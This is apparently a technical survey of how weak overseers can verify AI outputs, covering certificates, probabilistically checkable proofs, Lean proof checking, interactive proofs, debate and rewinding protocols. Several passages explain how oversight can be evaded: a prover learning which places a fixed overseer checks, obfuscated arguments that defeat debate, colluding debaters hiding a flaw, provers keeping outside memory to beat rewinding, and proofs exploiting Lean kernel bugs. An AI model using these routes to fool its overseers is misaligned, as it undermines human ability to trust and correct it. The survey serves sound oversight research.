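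Failures on hard questions don't seem to come from a general inability, either. A model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In most groups with any failure, the model had trouble with exactly one question and answered the other three correctly every time. If a model couldn't represent the check at all, we would expect it to have trouble with most variants of the same size. But such a limit could affect just a few images, so this pattern doesn't rule one out.

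The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and removed those that fewer than three of four people could answer. Both choices make models look worse relative to people than they would on a random sample of easy questions. The difference between kinds of question is probably real, because it also appears in the larger set they selected from, where people were most accurate on vision questions and models were least accurate on them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in models.

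Progress has been quick. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, scored 90.2% for consistency on vision questions, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for GPT-6 Luna. These models probably have broadly similar architectures, which is another reason to suspect that the low scores reflect training and scale more than a fixed limit.

A vote among several models may not catch the remaining errors, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three variants combined. A panel of overseers from different companies would usually agree on the wrong answer for an image like that.

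## Certificates that turn global properties into local checks

An overseer that can't find a loop of citations among 400 lemmas may still be able to confirm that there isn't one if the author numbers the lemmas so that each cites only lower-numbered ones. The numbering is a *certificate*, extra information attached to an output that makes a property easier to check. The overseer doesn't have to trust the author if the certificate scheme is *complete* and *sound*. Complete means that every output with the property has a certificate that passes the check, and sound means that every certificate for an output without the property fails the check somewhere.

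### A numbering for loop-free lemmas

Let $f(i)$ be the number that the author gives to Lemma $i$. The local rule is that whenever Lemma $i$ cites Lemma $j$, $f(j)$ must be lower than $f(i)$. For the circular document of four lemmas, this would require

$$f(1) > f(2) > f(3) > f(4) > f(1).$$

No numbers satisfy this, so every numbering breaks the rule for at least one citation. The same reasoning applies to a loop of any length.

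A document without loops always has a suitable numbering. The author gives 0 to a lemma that cites nothing, then repeatedly gives the next number to a lemma whose cited lemmas are all numbered. If the author got stuck, every unnumbered lemma would cite another unnumbered one, and following those citations would eventually lead back to a lemma already visited, so the document would contain a loop.

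Producing the numbering can take many sequential steps, but a shallow circuit can check it by doing all the comparisons at once, since they are independent and each is simple enough for AC0. With the numbering, an overseer that scores each citation separately and takes the minimum can give the right verdict on every document.

The overseer must see the numbers of both lemmas, which may be hundreds of pages apart, so "local" here means that each check follows a single citation. If lemmas are named by number, a page on which Lemma 12 cites Lemma 7 is enough to show that the order is right. But the overseer still has to look up Lemma 7 to confirm that it exists and states the result used in Lemma 12.

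VeryTrace, by Zhong and colleagues, has a rule of this kind. Each step lists the claims it relies on, and the verifier rejects any claim that doesn't come from an earlier step or the problem itself. This mechanically rules out circular reasoning, but it forces authors to write steps in logical order. Numbering the steps separately from their order on the page would let a paper state its main theorem first.

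### Labels for connected and disconnected networks

To certify that a network is connected, the author picks one point as the root and announces its name. Every point then gets a label with the root's name, a parent and a distance. The overseer checks three rules at each point:

- The root's name matches the announced one.
- If the distance is 0, the point is the root.
- If the distance is $d > 0$, the parent is a neighbor of the point and has distance $d-1$.

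For the six-point loop $u$–$c$–$d$–$v$–$a$–$b$ from Abbe and colleagues' cycle task, with $u$ as the root, the certificate is:

| Point | Parent | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $u$ | None | 0 |
| $c$ | $u$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $u$ | 1 |
| $d$ | $c$ | 2 |
| $a$ | $b$ | 2 |
| $v$ | $d$ | 3 |

If every label passes, each point has a path to the root, because each step to a parent lowers the distance by 1. The task's other six-point network is two separate triangles, and its labels can't all pass. In the triangle without the root, a point with the smallest distance breaks the second rule if that distance is 0. Otherwise it needs a neighbor with a smaller distance and has none.

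*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) describes a similar certificate in which each point compares the root's name only with its neighbors' labels. That is enough in a computer network already known to be connected, but not for an overseer checking connectedness itself, because two separate triangles, each with its own root, would pass. The certificate's author therefore has to announce a single root.

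A disconnected network has a simpler certificate. The author labels each point 0 or 1 and names one point with each label. The overseer checks the labels of the two named points and checks that no link joins a 0 to a 1. For the two triangles, $u$, $a$ and $b$ get 0 and the other three get 1. If the network were connected, a path would join the two named points, and some link on that path would join a 0 to a 1.

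For a million items, the certificates have these sizes:

| Claim | Label on each item | Bits per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lemma depends on itself | A number | 20 |
| The network is connected | Root, parent and distance | 60 |
| The network is disconnected | A side, 0 or 1 | 1, plus 40 bits to name the two points |

For a picture of a million squares, the second certificate is 60 times as large as the picture. Writing the root's name only once saves 20 bits per square. On a grid, the parent must be one of four neighbors, so identifying it takes 2 bits instead of 20.

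A certificate can also record a computation. To show where five balls end up after a series of swaps, the author writes down their order after each swap, which takes 7 bits per swap. The overseer can check every recorded order at once by comparing it with the previous order and the swap between them. If the record contains an error, the first wrong order fails its check. A similar record exists for any efficient program, so every property in P has a certificate that a shallow circuit can check. A judge that reasons in writing has to produce such steps one after another, but if the author supplies them, the judge may be able to check them in a single pass.

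### How large the labels have to be

Labels like these come from research on networks of computers that detect their own faults. Each computer compares its label with its neighbors' labels and raises an alarm if they are inconsistent. In 2005 Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg introduced the *proof labelling scheme* to study this checking separately. As *Optimal local certification on graphs of bounded pathwidth* (2025) defines it, a prover that knows the whole network assigns the labels, and a verifier at each point in the network reads the data and label there and the labels of neighboring points. If the property holds, every verifier accepts the prover's labels. If it doesn't, at least one verifier rejects, whatever the labels are. In *locally checkable proofs*, introduced by Mika Göös and Jukka Suomela, each verifier can read everything within a constant distance.

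Feuilloley shows that some help is necessary even to tell a path from a loop. In a loop of six points numbered in order, cutting the link between 6 and 1 gives one path, and cutting the link between 3 and 4 gives another. Points 1 and 6 keep their loop neighbors in the second path, points 3 and 4 keep theirs in the first, and points 2 and 5 keep theirs in both. So if every point accepts both paths, every point also accepts the loop. The minimum rule failed on the report with two revenue figures for the same reason.

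Very short labels don't solve the problem either. With 9-bit labels, the two ends of a link can have $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ pairs of labels, but a path of a million points has 999,999 links, so some pair must appear at least four times. Let $a$–$b$ be the first link with that pair and $c$–$d$ the last. If we cut both links and join $c$ to $b$, the stretch from $b$ to $c$ becomes a loop. The new neighbor of $c$ is $b$, which has the same label as its old neighbor $d$. Likewise, the new neighbor of $b$ is $c$, which has the same label as its old neighbor $a$. Every point in the loop that accepted the path therefore accepts the loop. This argument assumes that points don't have access to their neighbors' names, and Feuilloley describes a more elaborate one for when they do. Both imply that the labels need a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

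Some properties need much larger labels. The sizes below leave out constant factors and come from Feuilloley's survey and Göös and Suomela's *Locally checkable proofs in distributed computing* (2016).

| Property of a network with $n$ points | Bits per point |
| --- | --- |
| The colors already on the points differ across every link | 0 |
| Three colors are enough to color the network this way | Constant |
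| The marked links form a tree that reaches every point | $\log n$ |
| The network has a symmetry | $n^2$ |
| Three colors are not enough | Between $n^2/\log n$ and $n^2$ |

A label of $n^2$ bits can contain a map of the whole network. Each point checks the map against its own surroundings and then works out the answer by itself, so labels of this size are enough for any property.

Such a map doesn't help an overseer, which already has the whole output and lacks only a way to compute the answer. The last property is hard for overseers too, because deciding whether three colors are enough is NP-complete. Unless every problem in NP also has short, efficiently checkable certificates for "no" answers, some networks that need four colors have no such certificate.

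To certify a symmetry, the author can list where it sends each point, which takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits in total. The overseer then checks that at least one point moves, that no two points go to the same place, and that linked points stay linked and unlinked points stay unlinked. It can check this because it can look up any two points, however far apart. Feuilloley suggests label size as an intuitive measure of how local a property is, but label size isn't a good guide to how much work an overseer must do to check a certificate.

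### Proofs checked at a few random places

The overseer has to check every item in all of these certificates, because a false certificate may fail in only one place. A *probabilistically checkable proof* encodes the certificate so that a false one fails in many places. The overseer then has to read only a few randomly chosen bits.

Suppose the certificate is a solution to a set of equations about $n$ unknown bits, where each equation gives the parity of some of the bits. A wrong solution might break only one equation. So instead of the solution, the prover writes a table with the parity of every subset of its bits. For the solution 1, 0, 1, the table is:

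| Bits in the subset | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tables for any two different solutions disagree in exactly half their entries, even if the solutions differ in only one bit. The verifier runs two tests, which read five entries in total.

The first test checks that the table is genuine. The verifier picks two random subsets, $S$ and $S'$, and reads their entries along with the entry for the bits in exactly one of them. The third entry must equal the parity of the sum of the first two. If the table differs from every genuine one in at least a fraction $\delta$ of its entries, it fails this test with probability at least $\delta$.

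The second test checks the equations. The verifier flips a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, then adds the included ones to get a single equation for the parity of some subset $T$. If the solution breaks any of the original equations, it breaks this combined one with probability 1/2. To find the parity of $T$, the verifier picks a new random subset $R$, reads the entry for $R$ and the entry for the bits in exactly one of $R$ and $T$, and adds the two. Each of these entries is at a random place in the table, so the prover can't falsify only the entries used to check $T$. If the nearest genuine table differs from the prover's in a fraction $\delta$ of entries and the solution it encodes breaks an equation, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1/2 - \delta$.

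For any $\delta$, one of the two tests fails with probability at least 1/4. After 50 rounds, or 250 reads, the chance of accepting a false proof is at most $(3/4)^{50}$, which is less than one in a million. This bound holds for any number of equations and unknowns.

An ordinary program can solve equations like these quickly, so nobody needs such a proof for them. But a similar method works for equations that multiply pairs of bits, which can express any problem in NP. Its drawback is the size of the tables, since with 100 unknowns the first table alone has $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$.

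The *PCP theorem*, which Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed in 1992, shows that every property in NP has polynomial-length proofs that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it accepts any proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent repetitions reduce that probability to below one in a million. In later constructions, the proof is longer than the computation it certifies by only a polylogarithmic factor. Johan Håstad showed that three bits per test are enough if the verifier may occasionally reject a correct proof.

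This reduces an overseer's reading less than it might seem to, because the verifier reads only a few bits of the proof but still has to read the whole output. If it sampled the output too, it could at best learn that the output is close to one with the property. Such an output may still lack the property, since changing a single citation can create a loop. The verifier also has to choose which bits of the proof to read after the prover has finished writing it. An overseer without a source of randomness might check the same places every time, and a model trained against it could learn to get only those places right.

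### Formal proof checkers

Mathematicians already use certificates on a large scale by writing proofs that a program can check. In Lean, the most widely discussed proof-checking system in 2026, a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. If the kernel is correct and the axioms are consistent, a proof that passes establishes its formal statement, regardless of the proof's length or author.

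Whoever writes the formal proof does the extra work. In a review on Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow mentions the *de Bruijn factor*, the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human one, and suspects that it is very large in complexity theory. His *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a classic proof that uses the fact that a program can combine some bit strings and run an efficient test on the results in polynomial time. Fortnow thought this too obvious to mention when he wrote up the proof, but it is very complicated to formalize. AI has made such work easier. Soon after drafting the post, Fortnow added that OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result about complexity classes.

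On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of code. No one could have read it by then, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Several other checkers accepted it too.

People use several checkers because any one of them can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited an error in Lean's kernel, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers fixed the error within an hour of receiving the report. Nanoda, an independent checker, didn't have the same bug. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), one proof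 could exploit the Lean bug together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, so both checkers could have accepted an invalid proof.

Lean now comes with a kernel that has a machine-checked proof of consistency. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that users must still trust the set theory the proof assumes and the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program. A second version of the kernel, in a different programming language, makes it less likely that a compiler bug goes unnoticed. Breitner (2026), who oversaw the new kernel, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

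### When the formal statement is not the claim

A more common problem is that Lean may have checked a different statement from the one people care about. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) illustrate this in *ProofVMM* with the inequality $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$ for all non-negative $a$ and $b$. If the formal version requires $a$ and $b$ to be at least 1, Lean will accept a valid proof of it, but that proof doesn't cover the case $a = 0.5$. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In an AI session they studied, Lean treated the 1/7 in $12^{1/7}$ as division of whole numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the expression equaled 1.

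Mickus and Petkevičius audited a project that aims to multiply whole numbers in fewer than $n \log n$ steps. The project's website marked five of its ten goals as proved. Three of these proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. In the session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 theorems for one of the open goals. Lean accepted all of them, but none helped close the remaining gap. Only one person judged whether the statements matched, so a second opinion is needed.

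OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 set off a wider debate. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, explains which tests AI-written Lean code has to pass before it counts as evidence, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on the OpenAI papers. The post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture from 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

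Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raise a different objection, that a Lean proof may be valid even when the written proof it supposedly translates is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. It factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. The model wrote a correct Lean proof using the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

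Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their objection matters much more for an overseer that has to judge an explanation than for one that only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

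Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. But particular statements can be much easier. The Riemann hypothesis already had an expert-vetted formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof ends in exactly that statement, so people had to understand a short definition instead of 17 million lines. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch likewise sees the risk in how people code theorems into Lean, not in bugs.

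A new result has no vetted formal statement to compare against, so someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the result. Learned overseers aren't yet reliable at this. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests in which 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts that a result had been formalized were wrong because the formal statement was weaker than the result. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the results that had been formalized.

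### What a certificate requires

A certificate needs a precisely defined property. "No lemma depends on itself" is precise once the document lists its citations, but "this plan is safe" isn't until someone defines which outcomes count as unsafe. The evidence also has to describe the output accurately. If Lemma 1 uses Lemma 2 without citing it, a numbering can pass when the argument is circular. The overseer therefore has to check that each lemma cites every lemma it uses. This check is local but may take judgment.

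A language model that translates ordinary text into a checkable format can accidentally hide a flaw. Zhong and colleagues were concerned that a model translating a chain of reasoning might leave out a requirement that the reasoning violates, so they had one model extract the requirements from the question alone before another model translated the reasoning.

The prover must also be able to produce the evidence. When Wang and colleagues asked five models to prove that pairs of programs were equivalent, their software accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models revised them using its feedback. Every pair was equivalent, so an overseer that insisted on a proof would have rejected a fifth of these true claims even after feedback. Training models to supply certificates could reduce the share of true claims rejected, but some true claims, such as "no shorter round trip exists",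 may have no certificate short enough to write down. In such cases, a weak overseer may do better by questioning the prover than by asking for a finished proof.

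## Interactive proofs and debate for weak overseers

A prover can convince a weak verifier of some claims that have no known short certificate, if the verifier can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, the two exchange messages, and the verifier chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. A prover defending a false claim must answer each question before it learns the next, and it will very probably say something the verifier can refute. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites Adi Shamir's theorem that these proofs cover exactly *PSPACE*, the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes deciding whether a round trip through a set of towns is the shortest possible.

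### Catching a false total

With the *sum-check protocol*, a verifier can check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a document makes four claims, which we number with two bits $x$ and $y$. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if the claim has a source and 0 if it doesn't. If only claim $(0,1)$ lacks a source, the formula

$$f(x,y) = 1 - y + xy$$

gives the right value for all four claims, and we can also put other numbers into it. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 100.

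The true total is 3. Suppose the prover says it is 4.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for $f(x,0) + f(x,1)$. The correct one is $1 + x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover sends $1 + 2x$ instead, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, 10, and substitutes it for $x$. The prover's formula gives 21, so the prover now has to defend the claim that $f(10,0) + f(10,1) = 21$. The true value is 11.
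3. The verifier asks for a formula for $f(10,y)$. The correct one is $1 + 9y$. The prover sends $1 + 19y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 7. The prover's formula gives 134, which is 33 modulo 101. The verifier works out $f(10,7) = 1 - 7 + 70 = 64$ by itself and rejects.

The prover goes undetected only if the verifier picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the correct one. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so the chance is at most 1/101 in each round and 2/101 overall. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) shows more generally that, for a formula in $m$ variables with degree at most $d$ in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most $md/p$.

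Anyone can add four numbers, but the method also works for sums with a huge number of terms. Let $A(i,j)$ be 1 if Lemma $i$ cites Lemma $j$ and 0 otherwise. If no lemma cites itself, the sum

$$\sum_{i,j,k} A(i,j)\,A(j,k)\,A(k,i)$$

is zero exactly when the document has no loop of three lemmas. For 1,024 lemmas it has about a billion terms. Each lemma's number takes 10 bits, so there are 30 variables, and the formula has degree at most 2 in each. The prover sends 30 short formulas. The verifier's only long task is to evaluate the formula for $A$ at three points, which takes about as much work as reading the table of citations a few times. With a prime near $2^{61}$, a false total survives with probability below one in $10^{16}$.

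Goldwasser and colleagues rule out loops of every length by writing the whole computation as a circuit and running a sum-check for each layer, starting from the output. Each sum-check replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about a random point in the layer below, until only a claim about the input is left. For every problem in NL, including detecting circular lemmas, the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the input's length, and the honest prover runs in polynomial time. The verifier's work grows with the circuit's depth, so the method saves little on P-complete problems, which have no known shallow circuits.

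### Very shallow verifiers

In a sum-check, the verifier's messages are random numbers, so it can postpone all its checking until the end. It can then ask the prover to write out every step of the final calculation, and an AC0 circuit can check all the steps at once, as with the certificates for efficient programs. Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (*Verifying and decoding in constant depth*, 2007) proved that even weaker verifiers are enough for all of PSPACE. Their verifiers are constant-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs, so each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.

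Interaction matters a great deal for circuits this weak. *Verifying proofs in constant depth* shows that, in a related model without interaction, they can't handle even the property of containing exactly one 1. Minsky and Papert's machines with small windows couldn't handle this property either.

An overseer can therefore take part in proofs of properties much harder than those it can compute in a single pass. It needs random bits that the prover can't predict, and it must do exact arithmetic. An ordinary program is better at both than a trained network. The prover has the greater difficulty, because an honest prover for a problem in PSPACE may need exponential time.

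### Debate

In a debate, two provers defend opposite answers in front of a judge. Suppose a text describes 1,024 swaps of five balls, and Prover A states a final order that Prover B disputes. A must say what the order was after 512 swaps, which splits A's claim into two, one for each half of the swaps. If the original claim is false, at least one of the two new claims is false too, and B picks a false one to dispute. The provers repeat this step on the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single swap, which the judge checks.

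The same game works for any program with limited memory. A program that uses 100 bits has at most $2^{100}$ possible states, so if it stops, it stops within $2^{100}$ steps, and the debaters can narrow their dispute to a single step in 100 rounds. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can determine who wins a debate by trying all possible moves. As Chen and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved in 2018 that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with polynomial memory.

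This result assumes optimal play, so A has to know the program's state after $2^{99}$ steps, and B has to know when A's answer is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Using debate for oversight also requires one debater to argue for the truth, and they thought this would depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

On average, experiments give debate some support. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

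### When some steps rest on human judgment

By Shamir's theorem, a single prover can handle the same class of problems as two debaters. The case for a second prover comes from tasks that no one can fully write down as a program. Suppose a model drafts a contract with 1,024 passages, and the contract is sound if a certain lawyer would approve every passage. The checking procedure can ask the lawyer about a passage but can't inspect how she decides. Complexity theorists represent such a source of answers as an *oracle*, a function that a program can query but not inspect. A proof system *relativizes* if it works for every oracle.

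The sum-check doesn't relativize. In the example above, the verifier had to evaluate $f$ at $(10,7)$, which isn't one of the four claims. The verifier can do this if $f$ is given by a formula, but not if its values come from a lawyer's judgments, because no passage corresponds to that point. Debate avoids this problem because the judge can ask the lawyer if the last disputed step is a judgment about one passage.

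Without an opponent, no protocol can solve the contract problem by asking the lawyer only a few questions. Suppose the lawyer would reject exactly one passage. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but feed it the answer "approved" for that passage. It then sends the same messages that an honest prover would send about a flawless contract. The verifier has to accept a flawless contract, so it will accept this one too unless it asks the lawyer about the bad passage. If it asks about 50 passages, and the bad one is equally likely to be anywhere, it misses the flaw about 95% of the time.

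In 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved a stronger theorem, for oracles whose answers are random. It shows that no general method can verify oracle computations much faster than running them, even if the verifier can question the prover and only has to catch cheaters with limited computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares the computation behind the theorem to screening drugs. There are $2^m$ candidate molecules and $m$ tests, each molecule passes each test at random, and the prover claims that some molecule passes them all.

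### An honest opponent or a tolerant computation

Researchers get around this theorem by adding assumptions, such as that the prover has an honest opponent. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debaters need only polynomial time. In the contract example, both debaters review all 1,024 passages, then halve the dispute ten times until it concerns a single passage, and the lawyer answers one question. The formal model lets the debaters consult the lawyer freely, but in practice they would have to predict her answers. They also need similar abilities and a reason to oppose each other. If both debaters overlook the same flaw, or both hide it, the debate never reaches the flawed passage.

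In July 2026, Chen and colleagues replaced the opponent with an assumption about the computation. A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. This has to hold even if a wrong answer changes which questions come later. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover lists every question and answer in the computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list afterwards.
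2. It proves that these answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random entries, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers must be wrong. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, 90 random checks miss all the wrong answers less than 1% of the time, however long the list is. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it takes more rounds and more of the verifier's time. Its number of oracle questions also grows with the number of levels of follow-up questions.

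The contract isn't robust, because a single judgment can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human mistakes but doesn't help much here, because with three lawyers per passage, changing two of the 3,072 answers is enough to get a bad passage approved. So $\varepsilon$ has to be below 2/3,072, and the verifier needs more than 1,500 checks for a contract with 1,024 passages.

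Another of their protocols doesn't require robustness and needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding the answers, and the verifier tests them at a single random point. The protocol can therefore be used with a database, which can be extended to such a polynomial, but not with a lawyer's judgment.

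### Signed answers

In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues published an approach that works for any computation, robust or not. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and its answer. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without asking the oracle again, and nobody can forge one without the secret key. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that it has signed answers leading to the claimed output. The security proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The signer must also sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret.

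Signatures save the verifier time, but the lawyer still has to sign a judgment on all 1,024 passages. The method therefore suits oracles that can answer many queries with little effort, such as a database running on trusted hardware. It also suits cases where many parties want to check the same result, because the lawyer only has to do the work once.

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy, as when an employer wants proof that an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records. They prove that without signatures this is impossible for some computations with oracles, even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation itself. The impossibility also applies to debate.

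### Rewinding the prover

An overseer often runs on the same computers as the model it judges. Unlike an ordinary verifier, it can then save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to stop the prover from adapting its proof to the verifier's questions, as probabilistically checkable proofs require. The prover computes a long proof but doesn't send it. Before asking for each bit, the verifier restores the prover to the state it was in when it finished the proof, so no answer can depend on the other questions.

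This protocol still requires an $\varepsilon$-robust computation, but it uses no cryptography and works against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks the oracle roughly $1/\varepsilon$ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation when $1/\varepsilon$ is small. The verifier must read the description of the computation once before the first run. The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, a model with access to files or the internet could save a record of earlier questions.

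Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and classifies whether they come from a given digit, such as 5. It was right on 59.4% of random six-pixel samples. The computation was a majority vote over many samples from one image. As the number of samples rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80. These votes were about 0.31-robust, so if the claimed result is false, 76 random checks would all miss the wrong answers about once in a trillion tries.

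At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. But Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated a majority vote with just as little computation by drawing its own samples, without a prover. They also chose images for which the vote was clearly robust. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs with a reasonable amount of computation, but not that useful oversight tasks are robust.

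| Approach | Assumption | Oracle questions from the verifier | Cost elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | One of two equally able provers is honest | 1 for the contract | Both provers run the whole computation |
| Robust computation | The output survives a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers | About $1/\varepsilon$ | Cryptography, or more rounds and a slower verifier |
| Signed answers | The signer is trustworthy and the cryptography holds | None to check a signed answer | The signer answers every question |
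| Rewinding | The computation is robust and the prover keeps no outside memory | About $1/\varepsilon$ | The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation in the experiment |

### Obfuscated arguments

Halving a dispute works when both sides can compute the right answer at every stage. In the debate about the balls, B can follow the swaps and see which half is wrong. The debaters may not be able to do this if one of them can choose how to divide the argument.

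Suppose a dishonest prover says that a 2,048-bit number $N$ is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. The prover argues that $N$ has no divisor between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$, splits this range in half, claims that neither half contains a divisor, and invites the opponent to pick the false claim. Fast tests show that $N$ isn't prime, so the opponent knows that one of the claims is false. But picking the false claim in each of about 1,024 rounds would amount to factoring $N$, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. If the opponent guesses, it will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and the judge will side with the prover.

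Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. With prime numbers, the opponent can respond by showing the judge the fast test. In other subjects, long training might enable a model to detect a wrong conclusion without giving it evidence the judge could assess. The judge can't treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as proof that there is none. Nor can it reject every argument too long to search, since some long arguments are sound.

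In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If one of an argument's 1,000 parts is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover gains nothing by challenging these estimates unless it knows which part should have a different probability.

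The guarantee holds only if the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's and people can judge the smallest parts. An honest prover also needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A proof with 1,000 essential steps isn't stable, because if each step has a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%, depending on how the errors are related. Such a proof can still be valid, so this kind of debate may fail to confirm some true claims.

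### When the person checking makes mistakes

In all these protocols, the verifier makes no mistakes in its own checks, and the oracle's answers count as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues study a person who checks a language model's claim and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person keeps asking for details, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

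One example is checking a matrix product. To test whether $AB = C$, the reviewer picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two differ with probability at least 1/2. For 10-by-10 matrices, this takes 100 multiplications and some additions, while computing $AB$ the usual way takes 1,000 multiplications.

Suppose the reviewer gets 4% of such checks wrong, independently each time. A wrong product then passes a check with probability at most 54%, and a correct one passes with probability at least 96%.

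| Checks required | Wrong product accepted | Correct product accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | At most 54% | At least 96% |
| 5 | At most 4.6% | At least 81.5% |
| 10 | At most 0.2% | At least 66.5% |

More checks make it harder to get a false claim accepted, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true one. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees of this form that hold however the model answers, even if the rounds aren't independent. But to use them, someone has to supply reliable bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer makes a mistake.

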